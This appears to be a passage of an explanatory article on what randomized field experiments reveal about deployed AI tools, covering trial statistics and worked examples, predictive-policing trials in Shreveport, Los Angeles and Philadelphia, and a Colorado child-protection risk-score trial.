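# What randomized field experiments can and cannot tell us about deployed AI

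## What does a randomized field experiment measure when the thing tested is an AI system?

A randomized field experiment, or field trial, tests an intervention in a real working setting. Researchers choose at random who or what gets the intervention, then compare what happens with and without it. Medical researchers have tested new treatments this way since the 1940s, and economists later used the method to study schooling, job training and foreign aid. In the past decade or so, courts, hospitals, police forces and companies have begun to test AI systems this way.

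Some of these systems are decision tools, algorithms that give a score or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. A judge might see a defendant's estimated risk of missing a court date, or a nurse might see an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other systems are AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves, with limited human direction. For example, an AI customer-service agent might read a complaint, look up the order and issue the refund.

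### From a prediction to a result

Developers usually test a predictive model on a benchmark, a stored set of cases with known answers, and count its errors. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that this covers only the first step of a longer chain. The model makes a prediction, a person considers it when making a decision, someone acts on the decision, and an outcome follows. In the sepsis case, the model scores the patient, a doctor decides whether the score deserves attention, a nurse gives antibiotics, and the patient recovers or does not.

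Accurate predictions do not guarantee better results and, strictly speaking, are not required for them. Some tools predict poorly. In outside checks, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. But even good predictions can fail to improve results if people ignore them. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with a tool that recommended job programmes to caseworkers for the unemployed, in which the caseworkers largely ignored it. Heeding a correct alert may also make no difference if the patient is already on antibiotics. Even a weak predictor, however, could improve results if introducing it leads to closer oversight or more consistent decisions.

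A field trial measures the combined effect of an AI system and the people who use it, which is a strength but limits what the trial can explain. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomized trial of MAAPS, an advising programme guided by student data, found a gain of 7 percentage points in graduation rates. The trial randomly assigned students to the whole programme, including its advisers, so the gain reflects the advice and the data together. To learn what the predictions added, one would have to compare the programme with equally intensive advising that did not use them.

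### The average effect, with a worked example

Take a hospital that is considering a sepsis alert. Let Y be 1 if a patient dies in hospital and 0 if not. Write Y(1) for the outcome that would follow if the hospital switched the alert on for this patient, and Y(0) for the outcome that would follow if it left the alert off. These are the patient's potential outcomes, and the effect of the alert on the patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can ever observe it, because the hospital does one thing or the other. A trial estimates the average treatment effect instead:

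ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over all the patients in the study. The right-hand side needs only two averages, and these can come from different patients, as long as each group fairly represents the whole. Outside an experiment it usually does not. If doctors switch on the alert for the patients who worry them most, patients with the alert will die more often even if the alert saves lives. A coin toss takes no account of how ill a patient is or how well the patient would respond, nor of anything else, recorded or unrecorded. The two groups then differ only by the luck of the draw, and statisticians can calculate how large that luck is likely to be.

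Suppose (the figures are invented) that the hospital randomizes 4,000 patients, 2,000 to each group. Without the alert 200 patients die, or 10%. With it 160 die, or 8%. The estimated effect is −2 percentage points. The standard error, which gives the typical size of the luck, is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 2,000) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −3.8 to −0.2 percentage points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95 out of 100 trials. The data are therefore consistent with an alert that saves anywhere from 2 to 38 lives per 1,000 patients.

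Now suppose that doctors opened only half of the alerts. The 2-point difference is still valid, because it compares everyone assigned to the alert with everyone not assigned to it, whether or not doctors opened it. This is called the intention-to-treat effect. Looking only at patients whose doctors opened the alert could mislead, because those patients were not chosen at random. They may have been sicker or had more careful doctors. A hospital deciding whether to install the system usually needs the intention-to-treat effect, since doctors will ignore alerts after the trial too. The effect among those who use the tool if and only if they are assigned it, called the complier effect, is a different quantity, and estimating it requires further assumptions.

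What a field experiment measures depends on what is randomly assigned. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) examine a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a pretrial risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. The treatment was showing the judge the score. The judge then decided whether to release or detain each defendant, and the outcomes were later arrests and missed court dates. Showing the score made a negligible difference to the judge's decisions overall, and so made little difference to what defendants did next. This could have happened whether the score was accurate or useless.

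### Units, spillovers and sample size

The unit of randomization is what researchers assign by chance, such as a case, a day, a worker, a household, a district or a market. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that in trials of AI, the person who receives the tool is often not the person whose outcome matters. For example, a physician may see an alert when the outcome of interest is whether the patient survives. Researchers can therefore randomize patients, physicians or whole hospitals, and these choices lead to different experiments.

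The reason is that writing Y(1) and Y(0) assumes a patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own assignment. Statisticians call this assumption no interference, and it is part of what Donald Rubin named the stable unit treatment value assumption. When it fails, there is spillover. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes two common ways this happens on online platforms. People influence those they are connected to, and a seller who gains from an intervention takes business from a rival in the comparison group. A hospital alert can also cause spillover if the admissions it prompts fill intensive-care beds that other patients needed.

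With a decision tool, spillover may occur when the same person decides cases with and without the tool, as the Dane County judge did. Raji and Liu argue that people like to be consistent, so a judge who sees scores for only half the cases may disregard them, or may start to apply the scores' pattern to the other cases. Either response would make decisions in the two groups more alike. The trial would then measure the effect of providing scores for half the cases, when the county wanted to know the effect of providing them for all. The researchers who analysed the trial found no spillover between cases, but, as Wang and Baiocchi note, they conceded that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

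Randomizing by judge, clinic or town reduces the problem but makes the estimate less precise. Patients at the same clinic resemble one another, so each additional patient there adds less information. If the invented trial had randomized 40 clinics with 100 patients each, and the correlation between outcomes within a clinic were as low as 0.02, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02, or about 3. With the same number of patients and deaths, the estimate would still be −2 points, but the interval would widen to roughly −5.1 to +1.1, so we could no longer rule out that the alert does harm.

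Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With individual patients randomized and a true effect of 2 points, the 4,000-patient trial had about a 60% chance of producing a confidence interval that excludes zero. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 3,200 patients per group. If the true effect were 1 point, it would take about 13,500 per group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample. Small trials can also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 500 patients per group, only an estimate of about 3.5 points or more would be statistically significant, so any statistically significant benefit would overstate a true 2-point effect by about 75% or more.

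Medical AI has many such trials. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarizes a review by Lam and colleagues of 39 randomized trials, of which 17.9% were underpowered and 20.5% reported no power analysis. Yet 76.9% had results in favour of the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, where p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the AI had no effect. The invented trial, with a p of about 0.03, would not meet the stricter threshold, though it would meet the usual one.

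### Neighbouring kinds of study

In silent deployment, also known as a silent trial or shadow evaluation, the tool runs on live cases but its output is hidden from staff. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why this is useful. The model it describes used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-back images from the original data, it reached an AUROC of 0.90, meaning that it ranked a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one 90% of the time. When the model ran silently on new patients from August to December 2020, its AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

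The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but adjusting for both barely helped. The main cause was the image format, since the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team re-saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

A benchmark on the old images would not have exposed that fault, and the team found it without changing any child's treatment. But silent deployment tests only the first link of the chain, because nobody can respond to output they don't see. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent run in pathology can reveal technical failures but cannot directly establish that the tool saves pathologists time. Silent running is also useful inside a randomized trial. If the tool records hidden recommendations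 for the comparison group, as in Dane County, researchers can see how often people would have agreed with it anyway.

Before-and-after studies do let people respond to the system, but they compare outcomes with an earlier period, when other things may also have differed. In June 2011, a Kentucky law required judges to consider a pretrial risk score and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without a financial bond unless they gave a reason not to. Albright, whose study Liu and colleagues discuss, found that such releases jumped when the law took effect. But the law both gave weight to the score and made leniency the default. Because these changes began on the same date, the jump does not show how much each contributed. More elaborate versions of the design compare trends across groups or places, and they assume that those trends would otherwise have been parallel.

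In a laboratory vignette study of medical AI, researchers randomize whether a doctor gets AI advice when reading written case descriptions, then score the answers. Such studies are cheap and can show whether advice changes a judgment. However, no patient's care depends on the answers, and the doctor has neither a full waiting room nor months in which to grow tired of false alarms.

Company A/B tests, by contrast, are full field trials because they randomly assign real users to two versions of a product. They differ from other field trials mostly in their population and outcome. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) explains that only users who trigger the experiment, say by opening a certain page, enter it, and that the average effect among them need not equal the effect on future users. The outcome is usually something the company logs and cares about. In *Selling in the Wild*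 (2026), a trial that randomized visitors to 100 shopping and booking sites over 153 days, one main outcome was revenue per visitor, which measures what the seller gained but not whether shoppers bought what they needed.

Wang and Baiocchi searched for trials of algorithm-assisted decisions in papers from January 2023 to June 2026. From 5,000 search results they kept 246 papers containing 274 trials, 149 of them medical. Only 68 trials took place in real-world settings, and the other 206 were laboratory or vignette studies. The 274 include 21 before-and-after studies without randomization and one with an unspecified design. Of the rest, 189 randomized decision-makers, 52 randomized single decisions and 11 randomized clusters. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, each making 28 decisions.

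This was a rapid review in which an AI tool did the first screening and one person checked the data, so the figures are better read as a rough overview than as a complete count. It also excluded every study in which the AI acted without a human having the final say.

### When the treatment is an agent

When the AI system is an agent, humans make fewer of the decisions, or none. The agents in *Selling in the Wild* could search a catalogue, put items in a visitor's cart, start a booking or hand the conversation to a person. A trial of such a system measures the effects of its actions, including those no employee reviewed. Usually, though, people still make some of the decisions. In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba ran a 17-day field experiment, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Workers in the treatment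 group supervised an agent on the chats it was eligible to handle and continued to answer the others themselves. The experiment therefore tested a change to the workers' whole job. If supervising the agent distracted workers from their other chats, or gave them more time for those chats, that is part of the treatment's effect, and a comparison of only the agent's chats would miss it.

Because an agent takes many steps, researchers can also randomize inside a single run. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) tosses a fair coin at every eligible point, for instance to decide whether a proposed action proceeds immediately or is reviewed first. An early review may change everything the agent does later, including how many further decision points arise. But each new toss is still random given the history up to that moment, so the comparison at that point remains fair. This design measures the effect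 of an intervention on the agent. Measuring the agent's effect on a business or hospital requires a comparison group that works without the agent.

A harder problem is that the treatment may differ between users and change during the trial. The second half of Rubin's assumption is that "treated" means the same thing for everyone, which trials of pills satisfy easily. Wang and Baiocchi's methods assume an algorithm that stays fixed throughout the trial. They concede that large language models, the text-generating systems behind most current agents, break this condition because their output depends on how each user writes to them and can change as they accumulate context about that user. Vendors also replace the models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to keep the same model version for the length of the study and to treat a single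 trial as evidence about one specific configuration.

If researchers pin the system to one version, the trial estimates the effect of that version, which the vendor may have withdrawn by the time the results appear. If they allow updates, the trial still yields a valid intention-to-treat effect, but it is the effect of having access to the service during those months, averaged over the versions in use.

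## Has predictive policing reduced crime in randomized trials?

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast where crime is likely, so that police can go there first. Some systems instead forecast which people will commit crimes or become victims, but the trials below all concern places. Predictive policing grew out of hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on the few blocks where most crime occurs. Earlier experiments provide good support for hot-spot policing. Police can find hot spots with an ordinary map of recent crimes, so a forecasting tool is only worth having if it improves on that map.

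Police departments in Shreveport, Los Angeles and Philadelphia have run randomized trials of predictive policing tools. None of the trials gives convincing evidence that the forecasts reduced crime, but all three were too small to rule out a useful benefit.

### Shreveport: six districts

After receiving a federal planning grant, the police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, built its own forecasting model and tested it in a field trial in 2012. The model divided the city's districts into cells 400 feet on a side, about the size of a block. It estimated the probability of at least one property crime in each cell over the next month, based on past property crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the time of year. Officers' maps showed cells with a probability of 40 to 60% in orange and cells above 60% in red.

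The department randomly chose three districts to receive these maps and three to keep using ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, so the trial was meant to compare two ways of choosing where to spend it. RAND, a research institute, published an evaluation in 2014 that compared June to December 2012 with the same months of 2011. Property crime fell by about 40 offences per district with the predictive maps and by about 24 without them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

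With only six districts, the RAND trial's result could hardly have been statistically significant. The police department randomly selected two of four high-crime districts and one of two medium-crime districts, so there were only 12 possible selections. Even the best of the 12 possible results would occur by luck one time in 12, or about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Treating each month as a separate observation can lower this figure, but only under assumptions about how the months within a district are related. *Was the pope to blame?* (Taylor and Ratcliffe, 2020), a paper on the statistical power of such trials, cites RAND's estimate that crime would have had to fall by 30% for its tests to detect the effect.

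The department also did not deliver the programme it had planned. Commanders were supposed to meet every month and agree on what officers should do in the predicted cells, but the meetings never happened, and the two commands involved took different approaches. Command 1, which ran two of the districts, put two officers in each car, freed them from routine calls and had them question people about property crime. Command 2, which ran the third, put one officer in each car, let officers answer calls and concentrated on truancy and drugs.

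Officers' time on the programme fell 69%, from 1,149 hours in June to 351 in December, with most of the drop between August and September. In Command 1, the reasons were holidays, illness and injuries. In Command 2, officers preferred other overtime work, and too few cars had air conditioning for the Louisiana summer.

Over the first four months, property crime in Command 1's districts fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts, a statistically significant difference. There was no significant change in Command 2. These results are weak evidence that the predictions work if officers act on them. RAND chose the four-month window partly by looking at how officer hours had changed, and presented the analysis as exploratory. Hours had already fallen sharply in September, the last of the four months. Both commands also received predictive maps from the same model, so the difference in their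 results is more likely due to tactics, staffing or luck than to the forecast.

The early gain also reversed. In November, crime was 22% lower than a year earlier in the comparison districts and about 20% higher in the three districts with predictive maps. By then the comparison districts had greatly increased their special operations to deter thefts of holiday presents, drawing on a citywide pool of overtime that the districts with maps were not allowed to use.

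The maps probably gave police little new information. The predicted cells changed so little that the department's analysts soon switched from running the model weekly to monthly. RAND observers riding along in Command 1 heard officers say, when they looked at a new map, that they already knew where the hot spots were. RAND offers three possible explanations for the null result: too little statistical power, poor implementation, or a wrong theory. There is evidence for each, and the trial cannot show which of them caused the result.

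### Los Angeles: 510 days

The Los Angeles trial tested a model borrowed from seismology, where researchers use it to forecast aftershocks. It estimates the rate of crime in each small box of the city as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the long-run rate of crime in box n, and the sum runs over past crimes in that box, at times tᵢ. Each crime temporarily raises the risk, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off.

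Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department ran a trial randomized by day, with 510 test days in total. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately marked 20 boxes of 150 by 150 metres for each shift, where they predicted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Officers then received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked identical, and the officers did not know that there were two kinds. They were told to use any spare time to "get in the box". This is a better design than Shreveport's, because the same officers policed the same streets under both conditions.

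The algorithm clearly predicted crime better than the analyst. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports how each method did in one division on days when officers were not using its map. The algorithm's boxes captured 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's 2.1%, while randomly placed boxes would have captured about 1%. But 97% of the algorithm's boxes appeared again the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. The algorithm may have done better largely because it kept selecting long-standing hot spots while the analyst responded to the previous night's burglaries. A simple map of the past year's crimes might have done the same, but the researchers compared the analysts only with maps of the past three and seven days.

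The trial is best known for the finding that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%. To get this figure, Mohler and colleagues fitted a regression on the days with the algorithm's map:

crimes that day = division average + β × minutes officers spent in the boxes + error

The estimated effect was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol (β = −0.00098, p = 0.022). Officers spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each box, which works out to about 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week. That is a 7.4% reduction from the estimated 58.17 crimes a week with no patrol in the boxes.

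The trial randomized which map officers received, but not how many minutes they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had no calls to answer. On a day with a lot of crime they would have had more calls and less free time, so patrol minutes and crime could move in opposite directions even if the patrols prevented nothing. The researchers' data make this plausible, since the lengths of officers' visits followed the pattern expected if incoming calls were cutting them short. For β to measure an effect of patrol, patrol time would have to be independent of everything else that drives crime that day. Mohler and colleagues anticipate this objection and correctly note that randomizing the days made patrol time independent of the type of map, but it did not ensure that patrol time was independent of those other causes.

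The comparison that chance did create is between days with one map and days with the other. The paper does not analyse it as a test of crime reduction, but its tables contain the counts:

| Division | Algorithm days | Crimes per day | Analyst days | Crimes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 5.58 | 62 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 8.73 | 82 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 117 | 8.38 | 117 | 8.43 |

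Overall, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days than on analyst days. Even if crimes occurred independently of one another, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. This result is consistent with the 7.4% figure, which compares patrols guided by the algorithm with no patrol in the boxes. The same regression gives a reduction of about 3.5% for patrols guided by the analyst (p = 0.36). If both estimates were right, the algorithm's advantage would be about 4 percentage points, and 510 days were too few to detect it.

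The difference between the two slopes is smaller than its standard error, so the results also don't show that the algorithm's map worked and the analyst's did not, even though only the algorithm's result was statistically significant. Three years later, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) conceded in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the data were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm had reduced crime by more than the analysts had.

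Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the software. Three more of the seven authors sat on its advisory board, and the other two worked for the police forces involved. The paper discloses the company ties, which don't make its results wrong. But they are a reason to give more weight to the randomized comparison than to the regression on patrol time, because the regression leaves researchers more choices about how to analyze the data.

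### Arrests in Los Angeles

Critics of predictive policing worry about a feedback loop. If a model learns from arrests, and police have arrested more people in Black neighbourhoods, it will send officers back there to make more arrests. The Los Angeles algorithm used crime reports, most of which come from the public, so the loop would be weaker. Brantingham and colleagues used the trial to check whether arrests changed anyway.

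Across whole divisions, officers made about as many arrests on algorithm days as on analyst days, and the shares of arrestees who were Black, Latino or white did not differ significantly (p = 0.70). Inside the boxes, however, arrests were roughly twice as high on algorithm days. Southwest had 208, compared with 102 on analyst days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third.

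Their test does not settle the question of bias. They had no data on stops and searches, which are far more common than arrests, and they say they cannot tell whether the usual pattern of arrests was fair. A group's share of arrests can also stay the same while the number of arrests changes a lot. By their counts, officers arrested 182 Black people inside the boxes on algorithm days and 82 on analyst days. Fewer arrests elsewhere offset the increase, but people living in those blocks would have noticed it.

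Both maps sent police to places with a lot of reported crime, so the trial also doesn't show which neighbourhoods such maps select. The Markup (2021) examined this directly, using PredPol predictions that the news site Gizmodo had found exposed online. In 38 cities and counties, the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a comparison between an algorithm and an analyst will show little difference if both send officers to the same kinds of neighbourhood.

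### Philadelphia: 20 districts and very little crime

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested different ways for police to use crime forecasts. They randomized 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard at roll call where the software predicted crime and paid attention to those areas when they could. The second group added a marked police car that patrolled only those areas. The third used an unmarked car instead, with officers usually in plain clothes. The fourth carried on as usual, without access to the software.

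The HunchLab software chose three 500-by-500-foot cells in each district for one eight-hour shift a day. A three-month phase in the summer of 2015 covered property crime. The researchers then randomized the districts again for a three-month phase on violent crime, which ended in January 2016. None of the authors had a financial interest in the software company.

With marked cars, property crime was 31% lower than in the comparison districts (95% interval from 73% lower to 78% higher). In the eight hours after the cars left, the estimated number of shifts with a property crime was 40% lower (p = 0.072), so there was no sign that offenders had simply waited for the cars to leave. Districts with roll-call briefings or unmarked cars had slightly more property crime than the comparison districts. In the violent-crime phase, estimated violent crime was 56% higher with roll-call briefings, 24% higher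 with marked cars and about the same with unmarked cars. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The percentages are based on small numbers of crimes. In the predicted cells and the cells around them, the five comparison districts recorded 68 property crimes during the property phase and 24 violent crimes during the violent phase. In the predicted cells alone, Taylor and Ratcliffe report at least one property crime on 3.3% of shifts in the comparison districts and 1.3% in the districts with marked cars. Each group had about 450 shifts, so these percentages represent roughly 15 and 6 shifts.

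The cars also didn't spend the whole shift in their target areas. Police cars in Philadelphia had no tracking devices at the time, so observers rode along on 101 shifts and noted every 15 minutes what the officers were doing. In the property phase, at least half of the observed cars were in the target areas for only about three and a half of the eight hours. Officers left to process arrests, cars broke down, and a single block was too small to drive around in without leaving it.

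*Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) reports that some officers complained that the forecasts were wrong about places and times and did not account for what officers knew about their beats. Others said they had learned something from the software.

### How an effect can be "substantial" and "not significant"

Ratcliffe and colleagues call the 31% reduction in property crime substantial but not statistically significant. A reduction of that size would matter to any police chief, but it is only the best estimate, and an estimate that large could too easily have arisen by chance if the cars had no effect.

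A difference this large could quite easily arise by chance. The paper reports a two-tailed p-value of 0.208, but the "two-tailed" label appears to be a mistake. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, the estimate is −0.366 with a standard deviation of 0.470. That puts it 0.78 standard deviations from zero, for a two-tailed p of about 0.44 and a one-tailed p of about 0.22. The reported figure is therefore best read as the model's probability that marked cars made no difference or made things worse, which puts the odds that they helped at nearly four to one. A chief with a spare car might reasonably deploy it on those odds, but they are weak evidence for a policy.

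The researchers' main defence is what they call a floor effect. When an area already has almost no crime, crime has very little room to fall, and even an effective patrol is unlikely to produce a statistically significant result. They are right about the arithmetic. With a standard deviation of 0.470, property crime in the marked-car districts would have had to fall by about 60% to reach the usual threshold for significance. Taylor and Ratcliffe calculate that the trial had about a 14% chance of detecting a 60% drop in the share of shifts with a crime in the predicted cells, or about 25% by a second method that simulates trials from the actual crime data.

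Taylor and Ratcliffe then try out other designs. Their title refers to Pope Francis's visit to Philadelphia in September 2015, which forced the police to take a break between the two phases. By the first method, running the property phase for twice as long would have left statistical power at 14%, because the number of districts would have been the same. Using 46 districts would have raised it to only 32%. Making the patrol areas 15 times larger would have raised it to 85%, but only if crime rose in proportion to area and one car deterred crime as well in the larger area. Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge that both assumptions are generous.

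A floor effect explains how the trial could have missed a real reduction, but it does not show that there was one. Taylor and Ratcliffe go too far when they describe the marked cars as having worked practically but not statistically. Taking the 31% fall in property crime seriously without statistical significance would mean also taking seriously the 56% rise in violent crime in the districts with roll-call briefings, which nobody believes the briefings caused. Ratcliffe and colleagues do warn that percentages based on so few crimes tend to exaggerate changes.

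The researchers also defend the experiment as realistic. Earlier hot-spot experiments had put officers on the street for up to 16 hours a day, which few departments can sustain for long. A department could keep one car per district going, and broken-down cars and officers called away are part of ordinary police work. This is a good argument for counting every assigned shift, as the researchers did, since the intention-to-treat effect is what a department would get. The argument is weaker for the software. The researchers required it to pick three cells in every district, including quiet ones, and it varied its choices a little because officers in another city had found returning to the same blocks boring. Both changes made the forecasts less accurate than normal.

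The US Justice Department's review site, CrimeSolutions, rates the Philadelphia programme "Ineffective", although the researchers consider the marked cars effective in practical terms. The site reports that marked cars produced a statistically significant 46% fall in property crime, and that violent crime rose significantly in two of the groups. The paper reports no significant effect on either type of crime. The 46% appears to be one of the paper's estimates for the eight hours after the patrols had ended.

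### Forecast or patrol?

Even if the marked cars in Philadelphia cut property crime by 31%, that would not show that the forecast helped. The comparison districts had neither the software nor a dedicated car, so the estimate covers both together. The group with roll-call briefings came closest to testing the forecast alone, and property crime did not fall there. To separate their effects, the trial needed a group of districts with a dedicated car sent to places chosen from an ordinary crime map.

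The Shreveport trial compared two kinds of map, but the districts that used them also differed in tactics, hours and access to the citywide overtime pool. RAND recommended that future trials give both groups the same patrols for the same amount of time and vary only the source of the hot spots. The Los Angeles trial had already come close to this. Officers there spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the algorithm's boxes and 552 in the analyst's, a difference just short of statistical significance. But the 7.4% figure comes from variation in patrol time, and there was almost no difference in crime between the two maps.

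If a better map improves on an ordinary one by about 4 percentage points, as the Los Angeles regression implies, a trial would need about five times as many days to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, by the rough calculation above.

### What departments use now

Forecasting has largely fallen out of favor as a separate product, according to *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, the Californian city where PredPol started, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, and its clients later passed to SoundThinking, which had already bought HunchLab while still named ShotSpotter. SoundThinking now sells forecasting as part of a larger package,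 so some departments still have it, though they may no longer call it predictive policing.

The evidence did not improve much in the meantime. R Street Institute cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based forecasting and found six that were randomized, took place in the field and checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. It also cites a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, which almost never matched a reported crime. The low match rate is a poor test on its own, because most forecasts for a particular block and shift will miss even if the model ranks the blocks well. In Philadelphia, the comparison districts had no property crime in about 40% of their daytime shifts.

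Police have also begun to use generative AI for paperwork, which is easier to test than patrols because every report yields a measurement, while the patrol trials had to wait for rare events. *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024) describes a randomized trial in one department's patrol division, covering 755 reports by 85 officers. AI assistance did not significantly change how long the reports took to write. It could still make reports more or less accurate, which matters when they reach court.

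## Do risk scores improve decisions in child protection and other welfare services?

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year from people who suspect child abuse or neglect. The calls concern about a tenth of the country's children, far more than the agencies could visit. For each call, staff have a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. They know what the caller said and can look up the family's past contact with the agency. An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family, but a child whom nobody visits may be badly hurt. Several agencies now give their staff a risk score to help them decide.

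Risk scores for families are easier to test than crime forecasts because researchers can randomize individual households instead of whole districts or days.

### The Colorado trial

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) describe a randomized trial in one of the largest counties in Colorado. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers reviewed the new reports. They read out the allegation, looked up the family's history and talked until they agreed on what to do. They investigated about 30% of the reports, compared with about half nationally.

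The tool estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years. Its developers fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014. Staff see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. A score of 1 means a chance of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14%, and a score of 20 means 48%. The model's AUROC is 0.76.

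The model gets most of its predictive power from the household's past contact with the agency and doesn't use the new allegation. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse can therefore get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. Staff could already look up nearly everything that went into the score, so the tool saved them time and added a summary but almost no new facts.

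The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Each household was randomly assigned, on entering the trial, to have its scores shown to the team or hidden, and it kept that assignment if someone reported it again. A team member opened the tool in both groups, but it displayed no score for comparison families. Teams were free to ignore the score. They wrote it down in 73% of the cases where they could see it, and probably looked at it in more.

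Grimon and Mills linked the 4,681 children in the final sample to statewide hospital records and counted visits from 30 days after the first report until June 2022. An advantage of hospital records is that the agency's own decisions do not generate them.

### Fewer injuries

Teams investigated about the same share of children with the score as without it. Even so, children in the group with scores went to hospital less often for each of the six problems that Grimon and Mills used as signs of maltreatment:

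| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The main result is the 21% fall in injury admissions, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%. None of the six changes is statistically significant at the 5% level, and they are not independent, since one visit can count in several rows. Grimon and Mills therefore averaged the six into a single harm index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). These are intention-to-treat effects. The estimated complier effect on the index, for families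 whose score the team recorded, is a fall of 0.07 standard deviations.

A few children may account for most of this effect. About 1.5% of the comparison group had harm scores in the top 1% of the whole sample, and access to the tool cut that share by 60%, or about 20 children. Scores in this top group ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If those 20 children would have averaged about 6 standard deviations above the mean without the tool, they account for the entire effect on the index. Standard errors can be unreliable when a few extreme cases matter this much, but a permutation test, which reshuffles the assignments many times to see how often chance produces a gap this large, gives a reassuring p of 0.04.

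The cost-benefit estimate is based on the same 20 children. Grimon and Mills multiply 20 by $62,500, a figure for what a maltreated child costs the public, to get a saving of $1.25 million. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. The calculation assumes that the tool prevented the maltreatment of each child who stayed out of the top 1%. That assumption is generous, but a quarter of the saving would still cover the cost.

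### Why didn't the teams investigate more high scorers?

In Colorado, children with the same risk score had almost the same chance of being investigated whether or not the teams had the tool. The tool therefore did not lead staff to investigate more of the children with high scores, which is the most obvious way for it to help.

This may be partly because the need for an investigation depends largely on the law and the new allegation, and the score reflects neither. The agency had also, within the past year, already investigated 30% of the children with the highest scores, and another visit to them might have added little.

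Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped indirectly by summarizing the family's history, which let teams focus on the new allegation and on what had changed in the child's life. Some evidence suggests that teams with scores made better choices about which children to investigate. Among children who were not investigated, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, although this difference falls just short of statistical significance. Among those who were investigated, investigators found injuries on about 11% in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the comparison group. This second result is useful because it doesn't depend on hospital records.

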